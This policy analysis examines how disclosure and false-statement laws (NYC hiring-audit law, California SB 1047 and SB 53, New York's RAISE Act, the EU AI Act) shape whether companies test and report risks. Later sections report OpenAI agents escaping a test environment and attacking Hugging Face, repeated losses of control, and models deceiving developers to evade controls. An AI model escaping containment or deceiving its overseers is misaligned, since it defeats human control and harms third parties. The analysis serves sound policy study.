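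In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about insurance but share the worry about records. They expect companies to hide the findings of AI investigations unless governments change the rules on what opponents can obtain in lawsuits. They also want insurers to encourage or require structured reports before settling major claims. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in the market's success.

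The comparison with cybersecurity is closest for incidents. An AI developer whose model breaks out of a test environment must find out how it happened, much as a hacked company must, and its lawyers have the same reasons to prefer hearing the findings by phone to getting them in writing. The comparison is weaker for tests before release, because the virus test mainly protects strangers, while a company that looks for holes in its own network is protecting itself. That self-interest helps explain why legal risk rarely stopped companies from testing their networks.

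Lawyers have less control over records that computers make automatically. Privilege protects advice and analysis, but not the underlying facts, and courts have generally let people suing over a breach obtain the event logs. Trout and colleagues want standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to require logs of each agent's inputs, outputs and the software tools it uses. An investigator could then reconstruct an incident even if the developer's lawyers had not asked for a written report. But logs of a model's ordinary use would not show what it might have done in a test that nobody ran.

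## New York City's audits of hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain hiring software to have it tested for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results. The city has tried to prevent the kind of silence that follows data breaches, when lawyers often make sure that nobody writes a report. The City Council passed the law in 2021, and it took practical effect in July 2023. It was the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

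### Which tools the law covers

Employers use software to rank CVs, score recorded interviews and match applicants to vacancies. New York City's law applies when such a tool uses machine learning or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement about whom to hire or promote. An employer may use a covered tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and given applicants certain notices, according to NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the result. Most employers lease their software, but the law puts the duty on them rather than the vendor.

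The city's rules define "substantially assist" narrowly. A tool that scores applicants is covered only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the score alone
- gives the score more weight than any other criterion
- lets the score overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions

Whether the law covers a tool therefore depends on how an employer uses it as well as on how it works. Suppose two employers use the same software. One gives the software's score 40% of the weight, the interview 30% and experience 30%. The other gives the interview 40% and the score 30%. Only the first has to publish an audit, and applicants cannot see the weights.

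*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) found that software vendors had lobbied the city for narrower definitions. Civil society groups warned that the "substantially assist" test would let employers declare themselves exempt, but the city kept the test.

Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement. If it means one tool, an employer that ignored the law for a year would owe at most $547,500. Job seekers cannot sue under the law, but they can complain to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

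### What the audit measures

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from one group with how often it selects people from the most-selected group. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the software puts 80 of the men and 45 of the women through to an interview:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 200 | 150 |
| Selected | 80 | 45 |
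| Selection rate | 40% | 30% |
| Impact ratio | 40 ÷ 40 = 1.00 | 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 |

If the tool only gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial groups and for combinations of race and sex.

American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. An employer can be liable for such a disparity even if it didn't intend to discriminate, although it can try to show that its selection method is relevant to the job. A ratio of 0.75 would therefore be grounds for scrutiny, but not proof that the employer broke the law. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer in the example could publish its 0.75, keep using the software and still comply with the city's law.

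The ratio can also be much less certain than it looks, because many applicants don't state their race or sex. Suppose another 30 women applied to the same employer without stating their sex. If the software rejected all 30, the selection rate for women would be 45 out of 180, or 25%, and the ratio would fall to 0.63. If it selected all 30, the ratio would be 1.04.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) did this calculation for published audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. It found that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8, or 28% under the more realistic assumption that those applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

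An employer can also satisfy the law with a weak test. Auditors may use invented data when there isn't enough real data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that had generated applicants' scores at random, which reveals nothing about how the tool treats real people. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of a client's data that would give "stellar results".

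### A search of 391 employers

Few employers published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for audits as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, they searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed.

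| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents in a form that met the researchers' understanding of the law. But Wright and colleagues could not say how many of the others had broken it. They coined the term "null compliance" for this problem and listed seven reasons why a search might find nothing, some of them lawful:

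| Why a search might find nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use a hiring tool of this kind | No |
| It has decided that its tool isn't covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if its tool is covered |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses a covered tool |
| It has an audit but has decided not to publish it | Yes, if it uses the tool |
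| It has an audit and sends the notice to applicants by email or post | Not by sending the notice that way |
| It has put the documents somewhere hard to find | Probably, because the audit summary must be conspicuous |

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some were surely right, but outsiders cannot check. Another employer said it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Stopping was a lawful way to avoid the audit, and it may have protected some applicants from a biased tool.

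The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the search took place only a few months after the law took effect. Students also didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. However, there were still few published audits a year later. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 audit reports from 31 organisations. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies.

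### Audits that employers kept private

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts, and Wright and colleagues drew on the same interviews. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall short of the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

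Selective reporting would produce that pattern. One employer published an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, then took it down before the students began their search. The employer didn't reply when the researchers asked about it. It may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool in New York City.

Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection suggests that selective reporting is less pervasive, since 53% of its 116 audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because each audit covers many groups. The reports that Wright and colleagues studied contained about 30 ratios each on average, so a report could easily include one low ratio even if low ratios were rare overall. Still, many employers evidently published figures that a claimant could use against them. Wright and colleagues also don't give the results of the withheld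 audits, so some employers may have held back good results out of general caution.

The evidence on legal advice is weaker still. Wright and colleagues infer that lawyers may tell clients it is less risky to break the city's law than to publish evidence that could be used in a discrimination lawsuit, but neither study quotes a lawyer giving that advice. The interviews show that auditors had to negotiate with clients' lawyers over whether a tool was covered. One auditor said the first hurdle was often a client asking whether an audit was worth the money.

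A few clients seem to have preferred not to know whether their tools were biased. One auditor described companies that didn't collect data on ethnicity or gender because it was sensitive, and then claimed that their tools could not be biased. But another auditor had clients who shared little data at first and gave full access once early results suggested a problem.

### Why silence can be the safer choice

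An employer with a ratio of 0.75 risks the city's fine if it doesn't publish the figure. If it does, a rejected applicant or a regulator can use the figure as evidence of discrimination. When Wright and colleagues wrote, no federal agency had offered a safe harbour to employers that published audits under a local law.

Wright and colleagues argue that a discrimination case could cost far more than the fine. That may be true of a large class action, but the one settlement they cite was for $365,000, and the maximum fine for one tool over a year is $547,500. The settlement involved iTutorGroup, a tutoring company accused of using software that rejected women over 55 and men over 60. The fine is not obviously too small. Employers have reason to stay silent mainly because they are so unlikely to be fined. If the chance of being fined is 1% a year, even the maximum fine has an expected cost of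 only about $5,500.

The clients who bought audits and withheld them acted much like the developer in the worked example that faces only a small penalty for concealment. Unlike that developer, employers can also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so an employer that publishes no audit doesn't have to admit it had anything to disclose.

Job seekers can't correct for this by assuming the worst about employers that post no audit. In Grossman's example, buyers know the seller has a box of apples even when he doesn't describe it, but an applicant who finds no audit doesn't know whether the employer uses a covered tool. If she avoided every employer without a posted audit, she would rule out nearly all of them, including those that rely entirely on human judgement.

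### The comptroller's audit

The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. He concluded in December 2025 that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found only one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

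These were potential violations, and some employers might have been able to show that their tools weren't covered. Even so, the gap suggests the department missed problems that a closer look could reveal. The department had particular difficulty when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, according to a summary from the comptroller's office that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. Employers that published nothing were therefore harder to catch than those that published a flawed audit, which the department could check.

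Applicants rarely know that software has screened them, so they are unlikely to complain. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints to the department when they published their study. The comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and Employsome lists the handling of 75% of those calls among the audit's unflattering findings. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

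The comptroller made 13 recommendations. The department promised to adopt most of them, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, a firm that performs these audits.

### Changes in 2026

The department grew stronger in 2026. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave the department more money and staff. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list the hiring tools they use and prepare for investigations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also ordered a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

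More inspections would make it riskier for employers not to publish an audit, but employers would still be the first to decide whether the law covers their tools. An inspector would have to learn how a company weighs its software's scores before knowing whether it should have published an audit.

Publishing a low ratio may also now carry less risk of federal enforcement. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo in June 2026 argued that enforcement against unintentional disparities conflicts with Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination. But private lawsuits over hiring software continue, including one against the software company Workday. Illinois has gone further than New York City by banning the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions from January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026), so an employer there cannot comply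 merely by disclosing a bias.

WilmerHale also warns that the department is willing to pursue individuals, but that warning is about the department's work in general. Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers and, unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, doesn't require an officer to sign anything. The low number of published audits is therefore evidence of how companies avoid a duty to disclose, not of how people behave when they must personally vouch for a test. An officer who had to certify each year that her company used no covered tools would at least have to ask which tools it used and how much weight their scores carried. State laws on the largest AI models penalise false statements, though mainly those made by companies.

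## False-statement penalties in frontier AI laws

California came close to putting an officer's liberty behind an AI safety attestation. SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. The June draft, California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), required developers to make up to three kinds of statement under penalty of perjury:

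- A developer that wanted to be exempt from most of the bill's duties had to certify, before training a model, why it was confident that the model would not come close to having a hazardous capability.
- Within 30 days of releasing a model, it had to certify the methods and results of its capability tests.
- Each year, for every model that was not exempt, its chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a certificate of compliance.

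The annual certificate had to describe the hazardous capabilities that the model had or "may reasonably possess", the test results, and the risk that the developer's precautions would fail. Developers also had to describe their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to allow for changes someone might make to a model after training. Because the draft made capability testing compulsory, an officer who knew that nobody had run the virus test would have been swearing that the company had complied with a duty she knew it had neglected.

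### What perjury would have required

Perjury in California means willfully stating as true a material matter that one knows to be false, and it carries two to four years in prison. An honest but mistaken belief is a defence. However, a section of the state's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a knowing falsehood. An officer who certified compliance without asking whether the tests had taken place therefore could not have safely used her ignorance as a defence. She would have had more protection if the form had let her add "to the best of my knowledge", but the draft left the form's wording to a new state agency.

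Y Combinator, a startup investor, argued in a June 2024 letter that the perjury clause could send developers to jail for failing to anticipate how people would misuse their software. Wiener replied that perjury requires knowingly lying and that good-faith mistakes are not crimes.

Wiener was right that mistakes, such as failing to foresee what a stranger will do with a model, are not perjury. The critics had a better case on matters of judgement. Experts disagree about which capabilities a model "may reasonably possess", and a prosecutor who found a pessimistic engineer's email could argue that the officer had not believed what she signed. She would probably win at trial, but she might still spend years as a defendant, as Tim Brown of SolarWinds did in a civil case. A cautious officer would probably respond by listing in the certificate every capability the model might conceivably have.

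An Assembly committee removed the perjury clause on 15 August 2024. Wiener said that opponents had misrepresented it. The amended bill still required an officer to sign a yearly statement, but it no longer contained any criminal penalties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. According to Kiowa County Press, he objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of large systems, while smaller models could be just as dangerous. Because the perjury clause had already been removed, the veto was not a decision about it. The clause never took effect, so it is unknown how officers would have behaved under it.

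### SB 53 clause by clause

After SB 1047, state legislators put more weight on transparency and less on liability, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed. Newsom convened a group of academics, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Wiener drafted SB 53 to put the report's recommendations into law. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026).

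California's SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

| What the developer must provide | Which developers | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| A framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk | Large | The public |
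| A report on each new model, with basic facts such as its intended uses | All | The public |
| Summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part | Large | The public |
| Summaries of its assessments of the risk from using its models internally, normally every three months | Large | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
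| Reports of critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovering them | All | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The law does not require any particular test. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and checks whether a model has reached them. The developer must then follow its own framework. A developer that promises to run a virus test on every model must run it, while one that promises to "assess biological risks as appropriate" has much more freedom. A developer can also weaken its framework, though it must publish any material change within 30 days and give a reason.

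SB 53 also does not impose a general duty to keep test records. A developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes and must keep the redacted text for five years, but this rule covers only information that someone wrote down.

### The ban on false statements

SB 53 forbids all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how much catastrophic risk their models pose or what they are doing to manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban extends beyond the documents the law requires, so it can cover a blog post or an interview that a chief executive gives on the company's behalf.

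The penalty clause is narrower than the ban on false statements. It applies only to large frontier developers, and only the attorney general can sue to enforce it. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no penalty under that clause. No officer has to sign anything, and the clause contains no penalty for officers or employees.

The ban applies regardless of what the developer knew, but it exempts a statement that was both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". A company that sincerely but carelessly called its model safe would fail the second condition, so the exemption works much like the due diligence defence for people who sign a share prospectus.

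Legislators added the exception late to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes the law as weakened by industry lobbying.

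The loss of the audits probably matters more than the smaller fine. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that could face it, and a $10 million fine would have been less than 2%. But in the worked example, even a small fine was enough to make the developer run the test if an inspector could spot a missing test 90% of the time, and SB 53 provides no such inspector.

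### Staff who know

SB 53 relies partly on employees, rather than auditors, to report problems. It protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible manager about a breach of the law, or about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

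Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous reports and share those reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, except that anyone accused in a report does not receive it. An officer who receives the reports would find it hard to claim later that nobody had warned her.

The protection is strongest for an engineer who has seen a bad result. It is weaker for one who thinks the company should run the virus test when the company never promised to. No breach has occurred, and without the test she may struggle to show that the danger is specific. Legislators removed contractors from the protection, which may exclude some of the outside testers whom developers hire.

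### No test, a weak test and a buried result

Suppose three large developers each release a model that can coach an amateur through growing a dangerous virus. None of them says so.

The first developer ran no virus test. If it promised one in its framework, it has broken SB 53 regardless of what it says, and the good-faith exception doesn't apply because it covers only statements. If it made no such promise, it has no assessment to summarise and can lawfully leave the subject out. It then risks a penalty only if it offers reassurance, such as "We believe the biological risk is low." That statement might be sincere, but the developer would have to show that the belief was reasonable without a test, perhaps because a very similar model had passed one.

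**The second developer spent an afternoon on a test and found nothing.** Its report states that it assessed the model for biological risks and found no dangerous capability. That is literally true but could mislead a reader who assumed the test was thorough. If the staff thought an afternoon was enough, the developer acted in good faith, and the dispute would be about reasonableness. A court would probably look at what comparable developers do and whether the company's own engineers had asked for more testing. SB 53 sets no standard for how thorough testing must be, so this developer has a fair chance of avoiding a penalty. Under the 2024 draft of SB 1047, it would have had to disclose its methods to the state under penalty of perjury.

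**The third developer ran the full test, got a bad result and left it out of its report.** If the test was part of an assessment under the framework, the developer had to publish a summary of the result, so the omission is itself a violation. Any claim that its tests found nothing is false, and the people who hid the result can't claim they acted in good faith. But if researchers ran the test as a side project outside the framework, SB 53 doesn't clearly require the developer to publish the result. The developer could then say nothing about biological risk, as long as the rest of its report didn't imply that the model was harmless.

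SB 53 therefore most reliably penalizes a developer that hides a bad test result, provided someone discovers it. A developer that wants to put a reassuring statement in its system card takes the least legal risk by running a weak test. A developer that runs no tests avoids liability only if it never promised to test and makes no claims about safety.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when legislators first passed it in June 2025. That version would have fined large developers up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It would also have required them to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. But it banned only knowingly false statements, so it gave developers who didn't know their statements were false more protection than California's law does.

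Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. As in California, the company pays, and only the attorney general can sue. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California.

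New York also gives an oversight role to its Department of Financial Services, which polices the annual cybersecurity certificates. If the department examines AI developers as it does financial firms, it could provide some of the inspection that California lacks.

Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law, SB 315. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

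### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring tests as well as truthful answers. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, and must conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations.

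The European Commission can demand information from a provider and evaluate a model itself. It can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, refuses access to a model, or answers a formal request with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer that answers truthfully but leaves out its worst result could be fined for giving incomplete information. A separate rule covers misleading information given to national authorities, and its maximum fine for most companies is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

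A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail on the Act's requirements, and following it is a recognised way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also agree to draw out a model's full abilities when testing it, and to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model when they release it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, though it must still obey the Act.

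A company that had signed would have difficulty defending a virus test that lasted only an afternoon, and even more difficulty defending no test at all. Most of the detail goes to the regulator rather than the public, so a developer can admit a weakness without disclosing it to people who might sue. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines under them until August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties took effect, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

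| | SB 1047, June 2024 draft | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed in a later version | In force | In force from January 2027 | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| Who answers for a false statement | The signing officer and the developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| State-of-mind requirement | Knowledge, for perjury | None, but an exception for reasonable statements in good faith | Largely as in SB 53 | Intent or negligence |
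| Maximum penalty | Four years in prison for perjury | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Testing | Compulsory | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Largely as in SB 53 | Compulsory |

### Federal pressure on the state laws

The federal government "has actively opposed" state attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Federal Communications Commission had already asked whether it could override such laws, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta joined 23 other attorneys general in opposing the idea, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

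An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed in 2026 that Congress write the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and then stop states from making their own.

The FRONTIER bill would ban only knowingly inaccurate statements. If Congress replaced SB 53 with a similar law, a developer that called its model safe without testing it could defend itself by showing that it didn't know the model was unsafe. It wouldn't have to show that its belief was reasonable.

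### Whether developers will say less

According to Brookings, supporters of SB 53 hope that disclosure will produce the information that later policy needs. A ban on false statements could reduce that information if it made developers more reluctant to discuss catastrophic risk.

Developers will probably be somewhat reluctant to disclose more than SB 53 requires. The law requires only summaries, and anything further can only add to a developer's legal exposure. Developers are "encouraged, but not required" to disclose more than the minimum, but those that do get no safe harbour. The science is also unsettled, so a developer that publishes a frank estimate today may have to defend it in two years, when people know more about what its model could do.

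A large developer can't stay silent, because it must publish a framework and summarise its assessments. SB 53's good-faith exception protects estimates that turn out to be wrong. California's Unfair Competition Law, which has no such exception, covered companies' misleading statements long before SB 53, so lawyers who weren't worried about safety claims in 2025 had little new reason to worry in 2026.

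In principle, a developer can break the ban by exaggerating a danger, but an attorney general is far more likely to sue over false reassurance. The ban therefore most discourages statements like "the overall risk is very low". Losing such statements would do no harm where little evidence supported them, but some would have been honest summaries of careful work.

Alarming statements carry a different risk, because plaintiffs can quote them in court. In November 2026 four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law, asking a court to stop practices that the groups consider dangerous. The opening pages of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) consist largely of the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance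 that things will go "really, really badly" and a passage in Anthropic's amended prospectus about harm too great for the whole insurance industry to cover. The groups agree with these warnings, writing that "Defendants are not wrong."

If such lawsuits succeed, they will give developers a reason to warn less, whether or not there is a false-statement penalty. The penalty might even help a little, since a developer that privately expects a catastrophe could stop saying so but could not lawfully call the risk low.

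These arguments suggest that SB 53 will change the wording of what developers publish more than the amount. No study has yet compared developers' statements from before and after the law took effect. Such a comparison would have to account for share offerings, in which securities law punishes companies for leaving out risks.

### Complaints under SB 53

In February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public allegation that a company had broken the law. It accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reports that the safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

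OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI read it as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and had explained this in the safety report released with the model.

OpenAI is not known to have been penalised over its statements about its compliance. If the attorney general had sued, a reasonable reading of an unclear sentence would have been a strong defence. Failing to follow a framework is a separate violation with no good-faith exception, but a vague commitment is hard to violate. SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to make the framework itself vague, before they have tested anything.

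In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental AI agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It was the largest incident of the year, but it fell outside SB 53, which counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Assembly committee's analysis shows that legislators narrowed some kinds of incident, late in the bill's passage, to those that actually cause harm. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

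*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener now calls the gap a mistake. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 but later asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026). An expert told Fortune that stricter rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days after it happened, so a wider definition of a reportable incident would not have produced an early report. A developer that monitors its agents less closely will discover fewer incidents and have fewer to report.

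### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its main company over the attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming that it tested experimental models under strict control, with constant oversight and in environments secure enough to contain them. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had in fact ignored or missed signs for weeks that its agents were escaping, and had broken its own internal policies.

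The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law suits a prosecutor better than SB 53. The state only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, whether or not the company knew it was false. The law also bans "unlawful" practices, so the state can use it to enforce other statutes. The maximum penalty is only $2,500 per violation, but there can be many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson, treating each of its misleading communications about pelvic implants as a separate violation.

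OpenAI may answer that phrases such as "robust monitoring" are too general to mislead anyone, an argument that worked for some of SolarWinds' statements about its security. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit singled out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

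According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), one of the state's figures came from OpenAI itself, which told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as a stricter definition in the public count. But, as with Meta's research, a company that had never counted its incidents could not have faced this accusation.

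The nuisance claim partly offsets that lesson. Bonta argues that running dangerous models without adequate monitoring is itself unlawful, regardless of what OpenAI said about it. If a court agrees, a developer could be liable for failing to look for escapes, which a false-statement penalty alone cannot punish.

Neither named defendant is an individual, though the complaint also lists "DOES 1-100", a standard device that lets the state add defendants later. In June 2026, by contrast, Florida sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, alleging fraudulent misrepresentation among other claims and seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI and Altman disregarded experts' warnings while falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe.

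Florida's case is about harm to ChatGPT's users, such as encouragement of self-harm, rather than catastrophic risk, and Altman signed no safety certificate. To prove fraud, the state will have to show that he knew his assurances were false, so the warnings he received are likely to be central evidence. An executive who wanted to avoid being in the same position could stop making assurances, check them before making them, or arrange not to receive warnings.

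## What frontier AI developers test, record and publish

Like Florida's case against Sam Altman, many private lawsuits over harm from chatbots will depend partly on what the developer knew. Most are ordinary injury claims that don't involve a safety attestation. But an injured person's lawyer would ask to see the same test results that a developer would need before signing an attestation.

### How a test record helps both sides

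In a negligence suit, the injured person must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. According to Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a record of safety testing can help either side:

1. The developer can use the record to argue that it took reasonable care.
2. If the tests revealed a danger, the victim can use the same record to show that the developer knew about it.
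3. The record can also help the victim prove that the model caused the injury, because it shows that the model can do that kind of harm.
4. If the developer knew of a serious danger and disregarded it, a jury may add punitive damages to the victim's compensation.

A purely self-interested developer therefore has a reason not to test. If it tests and gets an alarming result, it has a reason not to investigate further or tell anyone. Fear of bad publicity already discourages companies from looking for hazards and disclosing them, and Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages them further. Regulators can make manufacturers of cars, chemicals and household goods test their products or report hazards, but he sees no comparable regime for AI. His evidence comes from lawsuits over toxic substances and other dangerous products, not from data on AI developers. He accepts that AI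 companies have motives besides self-interest, but thinks it would be unwise to assume they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

Not testing is also risky. If someone used a model to grow a dangerous virus and the developer had never run the virus test, the victims could argue that a careful developer would have run it. They would also have to show that running it would have prevented the harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks victims will often struggle to prove this because AI models are opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often accept weaker proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. A developer that skipped an obvious test could therefore still lose, though it would probably face less risk of punitive damages than one that had seen a bad result and released the model anyway.

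In Polinsky and Shavell's model, strict liability stops disclosure rules from discouraging tests, because victims always receive full compensation. Ramakrishnan doubts it would work as well in court, where victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. In his example, if people use a model through the developer's servers, the logs may show that a hacker used it in an attack. If the developer lets anyone download the model, which is more dangerous, the victims may never be able to prove which model the hacker used. Under a negligence rule, the developer at least has to consider that a jury might find the release careless.

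### When documentation is a defence

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues are more optimistic about documentation, arguing in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that thorough records reduce a responsible developer's exposure to lawsuits. American courts ask whether a company acted reasonably, which can mean doing more than its competitors. In a 1932 case, a court held that a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of reasonable care, even though most tugboats did not carry one. Courts could similarly judge AI developers by voluntary standards, such as those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Its guidance suggests having a plan to halt work on a system that poses unacceptable risk. Kierans and colleagues think that developers without such a plan may already be breaching their duty of care.

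In research on the nuclear industry, judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. But regulators require nuclear operators to keep safety records, and American law caps what the industry pays after an accident. An AI developer that keeps such records voluntarily has no such cap on its liability, and its competitors may not have created similar evidence against themselves.

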